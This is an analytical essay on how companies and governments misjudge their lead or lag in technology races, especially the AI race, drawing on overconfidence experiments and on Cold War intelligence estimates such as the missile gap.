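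The same reasoning could apply to an AI lab whose new training method works better than it expected. The lab doesn't know that three rivals found the same method that month, so it concludes that it has moved ahead. A lab whose big training run disappoints may conclude that it has fallen behind, even though every other lab has hit the same obstacle. In a period of fast progress, American and Chinese developers could all believe they are ahead of their rivals, and in a slump they could all believe they are behind.

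Shared burdens have a similar effect. In earlier experiments, Moore found that buyers and sellers negotiating under a deadline each expected it to hurt them and help the other side. In another study that Moore and Healy cite, students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon put their chance of beating a fellow student at 6% on average, when the true average must be about 50%. An electricity shortage that slows AI developers everywhere could likewise convince each country that it is losing, because each knows its own delays in detail.

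People who know more about the other side tend to misjudge their relative standing less. Participants who were less sure of the other person's score overplaced themselves more on easy quizzes (a correlation of 0.38) and underplaced themselves more on hard ones (0.27). This error should be small for a rival's released models, which labs and governments can test. Their estimates of hidden progress could be swayed most by how well their own work is going, because they can't test models a rival hasn't released.

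Overprecision followed a different pattern, with participants too sure about scores on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike, both their own and other people's. From each set of probabilities, Moore and Healy took the range of scores that came closest to 90% confidence. Participants were on average 90.5% sure that the true score lay in this range, but it did so only 73.1% of the time. The figure was 55.1% before they had seen the quiz, when they knew least, and 85.6% just after they took it. The theory that explains misplacement does little to explain overprecision, and a rational competitor would not be overprecise. Overprecision is therefore the error that most clearly contradicts the race models.

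### Entering a contest against people like oneself

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested what overplacement costs in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, 12 to 16 players each decided, without talking to each other, whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If five more players entered than the market could hold, the entrants as a group made nothing. A random draw set the ranks in some rounds, while in others they depended on a quiz or puzzles that the players would do only after making all their entry decisions.

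More players entered when rank depended on skill than when it depended on luck. Camerer and Lovallo also asked players to predict how many others would enter. Most of those who entered expected the entrants as a group to lose money, but expected to make money themselves. They knew roughly how many rivals they had but misjudged how they ranked among them.

Excess entry was largest when the recruiting notice had told volunteers that skill at trivia would pay. People who were good at trivia signed up, but they made their decisions without accounting for the other players having signed up for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect. An AI company would show it by expecting to win because its researchers are brilliant, when its rivals had hired from the same small pool. A government would show it by comparing its AI industry with the average country's instead of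 with that of its only serious rival, which is far from average.

It is unclear how general this is. Moore and Healy worried that recruiting volunteers under the name "Tons o' Trivia" would attract enthusiasts who overplaced themselves, but their participants expected to do no better than others. A decision to enter is also an imperfect measure of belief, because some people may enjoy betting on their own skill even when they know the odds are poor.

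Later work tied excess entry to how difficult a market looks. According to Collins, in *Overconfidence*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) found that people deciding whether to enter a market gave too much weight to factors about themselves and too little to their competitors. Too many entered markets that looked easy, and too few entered markets that looked hard. They seem to have judged whether they could succeed without considering that others would also find the easy markets easy and the hard ones hard.

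A company that judges its position in an AI race only by its own strengths may therefore spend heavily on a product that every competitor can also build, such as a chatbot for a common office task. It may also give up a difficult line of research where its rivals are no better placed. Learning more about its own strengths won't correct either mistake, because the missing information is about its rivals.

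### From overplacement to attack

Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars tend to start when both sides think they would win. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues looked for a similar link between individual confidence and aggression. About 200 volunteers played in pairs, each leading an imaginary country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds on the border. They could negotiate, build up their forces or attack. Before playing, each predicted their own rank among all the players.

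On average, players ranked themselves above the middle of the group, which can't be accurate for the group as a whole. Those who ranked themselves higher were more likely to attack. Men ranked themselves higher than women did and attacked more. The players who expected to do best tended to get the worst results.

The experimenters measured the players' confidence but did not vary it, so something else, such as a taste for conflict, could have produced both the high rankings and the attacks. The players also ranked themselves before they had played the game. Moore and Healy found no overplacement at that stage in their quizzes, so people may start out more optimistic about commanding an army than about answering trivia questions. The link between high rankings and attacks fits Blainey's account but does not show that a leader who learned the true balance of power would hold back.

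### National security officials who are too sure

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman surveyed people who advise governments, who are harder to recruit than students and volunteers. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took part while studying at four defense colleges. They gave the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

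Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The same pattern appeared in all nineteen groups, among soldiers and civilians, and among Americans and others. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident as the officials.

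This is overprecision, because the officials were judging facts about the world and not their own rank. Friedman measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, averaged over all answers. A person who puts 90% on a statement scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so confident mistakes worsen the score heavily. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. 96% of them would have scored better with less certainty in every answer.

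Friedman then tested whether a warning would help. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took them two minutes on average, and 643 others went straight to the questions. The officials who read it scored 0.274 and the others 0.291. Both groups would have done better on average by answering 50% every time, but reading the explanation closed about two-fifths of that gap, which is a large effect for two minutes.

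Almost all the improvement came from caution. The trained officials' answers averaged 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points for the others. The warning gave them no new information about the world. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not test whether the added caution lasted a month.

He also tested the effect of wording. He might ask half of a group to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 questions. Officials seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

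This bias could contribute to both complacency and false alarm about AI. If a minister asks advisers how likely China is to match the best American model within a year, their answers will probably lean toward yes. They will probably also lean toward yes if the minister asks how likely the United States is to stay more than a year ahead. The government's view of the race then depends partly on which question the minister asked. Asking both takes little effort, and if the two probabilities add up to well over 100%, that would be a sign that the advisers are guessing.

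Overconfidence persists when people express probabilities in words instead of numbers. In some surveys, officials chose from the phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. They were also more overconfident about the future than about the present, although the questions about the future may have been harder. Claims about who will lead in AI in 2028 are forecasts, and most leaders express them in words.

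### When overconfidence pays

If overconfidence only did harm, one would expect competition to weed it out. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler use a model to explain why it might survive. Two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each bears a cost c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger, but neither knows the other's strength exactly.

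An overconfident individual sometimes starts fights it loses, but it also gains resources that a stronger, more cautious rival fails to claim, and it doesn't walk away from fights it would have won. Suppose an individual is so weak that it would lose every fight, and its rival claims a resource half the time. If the weak individual also makes a claim, it gains the resource's value, r, half the time and loses an amount c in a fight the other half, so it comes out ahead on average whenever r is greater than c. If the rival makes a claim 90% of the time, r must be more than nine times c.

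In the 2009 version of the model, natural selection favors overconfidence when r is more than 0.7 times c. The threshold is the same with three competitors, and overconfidence spreads more easily when the winner of a fight loses little. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) also found that overconfident states had advantages in simulated wars. Evolutionary biologists suggest that overconfidence can raise ambition and persistence, help bluff opponents, and bring a net benefit despite occasional failures.

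An AI company could gain from overconfidence in the same way. A small lab that overrates itself may enter a field that larger, more capable companies have left alone, and its sincere confidence may help it attract investors. If the rewards from AI are as large as many people expect, r is high. By this argument, investors might do better with overconfident founders than with perfectly realistic ones.

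The conditions for this argument often don't hold at the frontier of AI. It works only if rivals back down, and the leading AI companies seldom do. The argument also covers only the gain to the individual, although the model implies that more valuable resources bring more conflict, which harms everyone involved. It also leaves out disasters that could ruin both sides.

The effect of confidence on behavior also varies between models. In Johnson and Fowler's model, an individual that thinks it is stronger makes a claim. In the safety races of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader that thinks it is far ahead slows down to be careful, and loses more often if it is mistaken. Overplacement could thus help an outsider by leading it to enter a contest, but hurt an established leader by making it think it has time to spare.

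### An AI race in the laboratory

Most of these experiments measure what people believe, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people do when they are ahead or behind. They recruited participants online and paired them as heads of rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned more points. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

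Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The temptation to cut corners was strong even when the maximum risk was 90%. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each finishes with 59 points. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so the expected score is about 99. If both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7 points.

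Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose it 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but those attitudes did not predict it. Players in the group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups, so people did respond to the risk when it was low enough.

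The findings about being ahead or behind come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In exploratory analysis, researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. The strongest predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. In the simpler versions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so.

A player's position in the race mattered less, and its estimated effect depends on the analysis. The next table shows how the log-odds of choosing Unsafe change with each additional step of lead. A negative number means that players took fewer risks when ahead and more when behind, as the paper's title implies. The estimates in the right-hand column account for what the player did in the first round, while those in the middle column do not.

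| Moves in the previous round | First move ignored | First move included |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.24 (p = 0.113) | −0.30 (p = 0.048) |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Fernández Domingos and Han report the top row, and the other rows come from adding their coefficients. Falling behind is clearly associated with more risk-taking only when both players have just chosen Safe, and even then the result is statistically significant (p < 0.05) in only one of the two versions. After a player has chosen Unsafe, the association reverses, and players who are ahead are more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players chose Unsafe in 58% of their decisions, so the situation that best fits the title, in which both have just chosen Safe, arose in a minority of cases.

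The title's claim could still be right. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so players who are ahead tend to be those who prefer Unsafe anyway. That difference could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. The first move is a rough measure of a player's preference, and adjusting for it shifts every number in the table slightly in the title's favor. But "drives" is a causal claim, and to test it an experimenter would have to randomly assign some players to start behind.

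The finding about the rival's last move is also uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own baseline. In that type of analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the player's own last move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again, and the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs that took risks throughout the race. All versions of the exploratory analysis leave most of the variation in players' choices unexplained.

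The experiment also provides little evidence about mistaken beliefs, because players could see both positions, both players' risks and every past move. It matches the public-information case in the race models, and the prize always goes to the player with more steps. To study beliefs, an experimenter could give some players vague or false reports of their rival's position and compare their choices with those of players who know the true position.

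Wargames about AI haven't filled this gap. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. They report that races tend to be destabilizing and that players often reach international agreements that prove fragile. These are the organizers' impressions, and the organizers did not randomly vary what teams believed about the lead. They could easily do so by giving one team an intelligence report that puts its rival two months behind and another team a report that puts its rival twelve months behind.

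### From the laboratory to cabinets and boards

Governments and companies probably also misjudge how they rank against rivals after easy or hard tasks. The error requires only that people know more about themselves than about their rivals. This is true of cabinets as well as students taking a quiz, and the gap in knowledge is wider when rivals hide their best models. Higher stakes don't remove the gap, although they give a government reason to spend money on narrowing it.

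Risk-taking is harder to extrapolate. Moore and Healy's participants took home about $20 each, and the prize in the AI race experiment was £2. Someone who gambles with £2 may be far more careful with a company or a country. But a leader who regards losing the real AI race as a national catastrophe may accept dangers that no student would accept for a small sum. A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an accident with a powerful AI system could hurt people everywhere.

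Cabinets and boards also decide as groups. Friedman reviews research in which discussion reduced individual biases, left them unchanged or made them worse. Groups with varied views tend to do better because members tell each other things they didn't know, while groups that already agree tend to become more extreme as they talk. A board whose members joined a company because they believed it would win looks more like the second kind. A chief executive who dominates the discussion can also spread their overconfidence to the whole company.

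The best evidence that organizations can overcome overprecision comes from real intelligence reports. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit that covers the Middle East and found its analysts underconfident, whereas Friedman found overconfidence in his surveys. Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, formal assessments that American intelligence agencies write together. Those judgments were overconfident at first but improved over time. They resemble judgments about AI competitors because both concern what a secretive rival can build and how soon.

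Analysts who write such reports have time, colleagues who check their work and some chance of learning whether they were right. The officials above them often rely on intuition. Friedman cites the Bush administration, whose senior members made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilize the country. A careful estimate of a rival's AI program helps only if decision-makers read it and believe it over their own impressions.

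## Past technology races in which one side misjudged the other

Historians can check old estimates of a rival against captured documents, satellite photographs and the rival's own archives. The best records concern nuclear weapons, because American intelligence agencies made estimates with specific dates and numbers and have since declassified many of them.

### The German bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. They had good reason to worry about Germany, where chemists had split the uranium atom eight months earlier and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, still worked. The Allies knew almost nothing about his work.

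Roosevelt approved serious funding for atomic bomb work only in October 1941. In June 1942, as the American effort grew into the Manhattan Project, Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale bomb program for practical reasons. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* therefore treats the Manhattan Project as a sprint in a race that wasn't happening. Both countries had been studying the bomb until 1942, so the Allies' belief that they were racing Germany was a reasonable guess at first but became outdated. Fear of a German bomb brought the project money and recruits, though nobody seems to have invented it for that purpose.

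The Allies learned that they had overestimated the German bomb program from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for it. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team found a German physicist's papers, which showed that the work was still at an early stage. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, says in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. The Alsos findings don't support this, since Heisenberg's team had never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

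The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he no longer had a reason to be there, but hardly anyone followed him. By then the project had other reasons to continue. The United States was still at war with Japan, it had spent vast sums, and some of its leaders were already thinking about the Soviet Union. It tested the first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

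### The Soviet bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In October 1946 the intelligence office responsible, which soon became part of the CIA, expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury shows that the office's forecasts then became more precise and less accurate. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It recirculated the same dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

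Analysts forecasting when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb believed that a shortage of uranium had held back its program, because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore and restricted exports of processing equipment. They based their timetable on the Manhattan Project. But the Soviet Union had the help of captured German scientists, spies inside the American project and, most importantly, the certainty that a bomb would work. A leader's own development time is therefore a poor estimate of how long a follower will take to catch up, because the follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

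Good evidence against the forecast arrived early, in January 1947, when a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much pure calcium, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which were wrong, and decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore to make that much uranium.

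In June 1947 American analysts calculated that if Soviet progress matched the American pace, the first Soviet bomb could come no earlier than January 1950, which was only four months too late. But they treated this date as the worst case, and later moved further from the right answer. The July 1948 estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, called even mid-1950 only "remotely possible". It also reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That may well have been true, but it was weak evidence of how soon the delays would end.

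American intelligence underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, describes how an air filter on an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test on September 3, 1949. The dust set off the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. The estimators were so cut off from the detection work that on September 20, three days before President Truman announced the test, they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months". History News Network puts it at one to four years, depending on the forecast date.

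No one clearly gained much from this estimate, though a distant date suited a government that was holding down military spending. The surprise of the Soviet test quickly changed policy. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, over the objections of J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other scientists. In April, officials completed NSC-68, a policy paper that called for massive military spending. Truman didn't commit to spending on that scale until North Korea invaded the South in June, so the Soviet test explains only part of the build-up. According to Burr, the Soviet bomb also emboldened Stalin to support that invasion.

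American estimates of Soviet nuclear capability then went from too low to too high. Within weeks of Truman's announcement, the Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States, but the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951.

### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4. Americans were shocked, and commentators still call a rival's unexpected success, such as a new AI model, a "Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union had come first in both, but Americans wrongly inferred that it would soon have far more missiles ready to fire than the United States.

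In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 new Bison bombers. The Air Force assumed that twice as many existed, estimated how fast the factory could build them, and expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then checked the tail numbers in photographs. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was building in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. By August 1960, the official estimate was 135 heavy bombers and tankers.

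Belief in this "bomber gap" collapsed just as Sputnik went up. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Fred Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. They had derived it from the number of American targets they thought Moscow wanted to hit, and they still thought Moscow wanted to hit those targets after the bomber forecast failed.

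In November 1957, American intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. About four weeks later, they moved the date up to between mid-1960 and mid-1961 in a special estimate, though they had no direct evidence that the Soviets had deployed a single missile.

Later estimates counted launchers, since a missile can't be fired without one. The table compares their forecasts with the launcher counts that American analysts established afterward. The August 1960 figures in the "main estimate" columns are the CIA's, because the agencies couldn't agree on a single estimate.

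| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Air Force for mid-1961 | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Air Force for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

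The February 1960 estimate for a date only sixteen months away was 35 to 50 times too high. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within everyone else's range, so its famous exaggeration doesn't explain the error.

### Why the agencies disagreed

An August 1960 estimate in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programs. The CIA's director chose the program that would lead to 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force chose the one with 700, and the Army and Navy chose the one with 200. The agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes.

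Each service favored the forecast that suited its budget interests. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would operate, and the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for the same money. The lowest forecast was the closest to the truth, but that doesn't show that the Army and Navy reasoned better, since someone who always gives low estimates will be right whenever the threat is small. Kaplan reports that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, because he doubted that any other country could do what he and his colleagues had done during the war.

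Analysts had searched for launch sites, production and troop training and found almost nothing. Most agencies called this evidence insufficient and relied instead on what they supposed Moscow wanted. The Army's one good argument was that much of this evidence counted against a large program, and that dismissing it produced overestimates.

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built America's Atlas missile, knew from experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. He saw that six tests didn't fit the forecast of hundreds of Soviet missiles and concluded that the CIA was missing tests, but it was the forecast that was wrong. Convair stood to win contracts if the Soviet program was thought to be large, and Senator Stuart Symington, who took up Lanphier's claim, was preparing to run for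 president.

Secrecy made the error harder to correct. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because an aide had investigated how the bomber gap had disappeared. He also knew about the U-2, a spy plane that photographed the Soviet Union from high altitude, but he couldn't mention it to Congress. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, no longer received the joint estimates after 1958. They tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with as few as 150 missiles, which they thought was cautious, and had no way of knowing that some agencies expected only 50. In the terms of the laboratory studies, their range was overprecise because everything in it came from one source.

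The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a February 1961 briefing note by Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates of Soviet missile strength. Kent wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that his office would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important for it to refuse. Politicians quoted the numbers without mentioning these doubts.

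Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting of mass-produced missiles. Stalin, by contrast, had hidden his atomic bomb to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up. A rival may therefore want to look stronger or weaker than it is, and its statements alone won't reveal which.

### How the gap closed

U-2 flights photographed the Soviet test ranges but missed most of the places where missiles might be. The flights ended when Soviet air defenses shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Three months later, the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax.

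To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that there weren't many missile complexes they had failed to find, and the strength of that evidence depended on how much of the country they had searched. Suppose the Soviet Union had eight complexes, each equally likely to be anywhere in the suitable area. A search of a tenth of that area would miss all eight 43% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence. A search of half the area would miss all eight only 0.4% of the time. By September 1961 the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas.

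That month's estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the figure for the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. According to the estimate, the first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and in about 1958 Moscow had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. American analysts had overestimated the force because they saw successful tests and assumed that mass deployment would follow. The Air Force still dissented, putting the force at about 50.

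By then the United States was ahead, and Bird and Bird think it probably had been since 1959. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. According to Military Wiki, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, looked at Corona photographs soon after taking office and said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

The American build-up continued anyway. Kennedy's administration had already sped up the Minuteman missile and the Polaris submarine, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Some of the build-up made sense even without a missile gap, because missiles in hardened silos and submarines were harder to destroy than bombers on open runways, and analysts still expected the Soviet force to grow. But McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had had better information about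 Soviet plans.

Correcting the American false alarm undercut Khrushchev's claims of superiority during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and in October of that year the administration said publicly that America was far ahead. Many historians think that this exposure made Khrushchev fear Soviet weakness and helped persuade him to put medium-range missiles in Cuba in 1962.

### Forecasts that were too low

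The missile gap left many Americans convinced that their government always exaggerated Soviet strength. To test that belief, Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that appeared in the defense secretaries' annual statements from 1962 on and could be checked by mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts that mostly covered launchers already under construction, because those required little judgment.

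This gave him 51 forecasts, each with a high and a low figure. The midpoint exceeded the actual Soviet number in only two cases, and even the high figure reached it in only nine. The next table shows the average midpoint as a share of the actual total. For missiles, it also shows predicted growth as a share of actual growth, which is a harder test because it excludes launchers that analysts could already see.

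| Weapon | Forecasts | Share of actual total | Share of actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | – |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | – |

The forecasts didn't improve as evidence accumulated. In 1965 McNamara saw no sign that Moscow wanted a force as large as America's. In January 1968 his department reported that Soviet ICBM launchers had grown from 340 to 720 in a year, and predicted that growth would slow. Wohlstetter partly blames embarrassment over the missile gap, which pushed forecasters toward the opposite error. He also blames a theory popular in Washington that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy some enemy cities. Americans assumed that Soviet planners agreed.

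Wohlstetter's count is the most systematic evidence in this field, but its 51 forecasts are not independent tests. A few officials made them all, about four kinds of weapon, and one wrong assumption about Soviet intentions could have made most of them wrong. Wohlstetter also had a stake in the argument. His 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" had warned that a Soviet first strike could cripple America's bombers. Kaplan thinks the article made the idea of a missile gap intellectually respectable, although Wohlstetter rejected comparisons of missile numbers.

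An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that officials had usually overestimated the danger, and that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the estimated "worst case". That is hard to reconcile with the figures for missiles and bombers in the 1960s, which show that the actual number exceeded the highest official estimate in 42 of 51 cases. The essay's claim fits the 1970s better, when many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles on the ground. The American ICBM force had about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, and some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) found that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that the window never existed.

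Wohlstetter's second article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, adds that overestimating a rival need not lead to more weapons. McNamara decided against a large missile defense of American cities because he expected Soviet offensive forces to grow enough to overwhelm it. An actor's response to a rival's strength depends on whether it thinks the response would work. Underestimates can also be expensive. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on air defenses against bombers, partly because planners didn't expect to face ICBMs before the late 1960s.

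### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason, understand speech and translate languages. Its engineers planned to use logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and to run it on many specially designed processors at once. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in cars and memory chips, and many Western observers assumed they would do the same in computing. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck urged the United States to respond. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold the kind of software they were promoting.

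American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA had its own reasons for the program, but the Japanese threat helped win support for it in Congress. Britain also launched the Alvey Programme in 1983, with about £350 million from government and industry.

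Japan spent roughly $400 million and built working parallel machines and a programming language for them. It didn't build computers that could converse or reason as its planners had hoped, and industry had little use for the machines, partly because ordinary processors had become much faster. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry gave the software away.

The Japanese published their plans and welcomed foreign visitors, so Western observers knew what the project was trying to do and roughly what it cost. They misjudged whether the method would work, and so did the Japanese. The American and British programs also fell short of their most ambitious goals, although they trained researchers and advanced parallel computing. DARPA cut back its AI work in the late 1980s mainly because its own results were disappointing, not because Japan had turned out to be less of a threat.

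### What the errors have in common

In most of these cases, where analysts lacked information about a rival, they assumed it resembled their own side. American physicists knew that they would build a bomb if they could, so they assumed that Heisenberg would too. The CIA used the Manhattan Project's timetable to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb, Air Force analysts estimated Soviet missile numbers from American targeting studies, and McNamara's department assumed that Moscow held an American theory of deterrence. Moore and Healy's quiz takers did something similar when they estimated other people's scores partly from their own.

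Comparisons with American experience were useful when they told analysts what evidence to look for. From what American contractors said about building missile sites, CIA analysts worked out that a force of 500 Soviet missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. That many workers should have left traces, so the absence of traces was evidence against a force of that size. The comparisons misled analysts who used them in place of evidence. An American official today might use an American lab's experience to work out what a large secret training run in China would require, and then look for the power supply and the chips. It would be riskier to assume that a Chinese lab wants to do such a run because an American lab would.

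The cases also suggest that policy changes faster when a rival proves stronger than expected than when it proves weaker. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb within five months of the Soviet test. But the Manhattan Project continued after the Alsos mission, and the missile build-up continued after the September 1961 estimate. Programs acquire workers, contractors and new purposes, so removing the original reason doesn't necessarily stop them. Five cases can't establish a rule, however, and McNamara's decision on missile defense shows that a government can respond to a stronger rival by building less.

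### The estimates nobody remembers

These cases are famous because someone was badly wrong, so they can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals. Correct estimates usually don't lead to scandals, inquiries or books. The September 1961 estimate is remembered for the error it corrected, but it also correctly forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91.

The forecasts of medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America, are even less well known. In August 1960, at the height of the missile gap, the agencies predicted 250 launchers for mid-1961. The September 1961 estimate, based on much better evidence, was 250 to 300. The analysts had been nearly right about these missiles, despite badly overestimating ICBMs. They were less accurate about later years, because they had expected the force to stay at 250 and the new estimate for 1962–63 was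 350 to 450. Wohlstetter reckons that the underestimate of medium- and intermediate-range launchers for 1963 roughly offset the overestimate of ICBMs.

Errors are also easier to remember when a single event exposes them. Sputnik and the 1949 Soviet atomic test each happened on one day, while the underestimates of the 1960s came to light over years of budget statements. Complacency that ends in a shock may therefore seem more common than complacency that fades slowly. Most of the evidence is also American, because the United States has declassified so much. Soviet, German and Japanese officials must have misjudged their rivals too, but fewer of their estimates are available to check.

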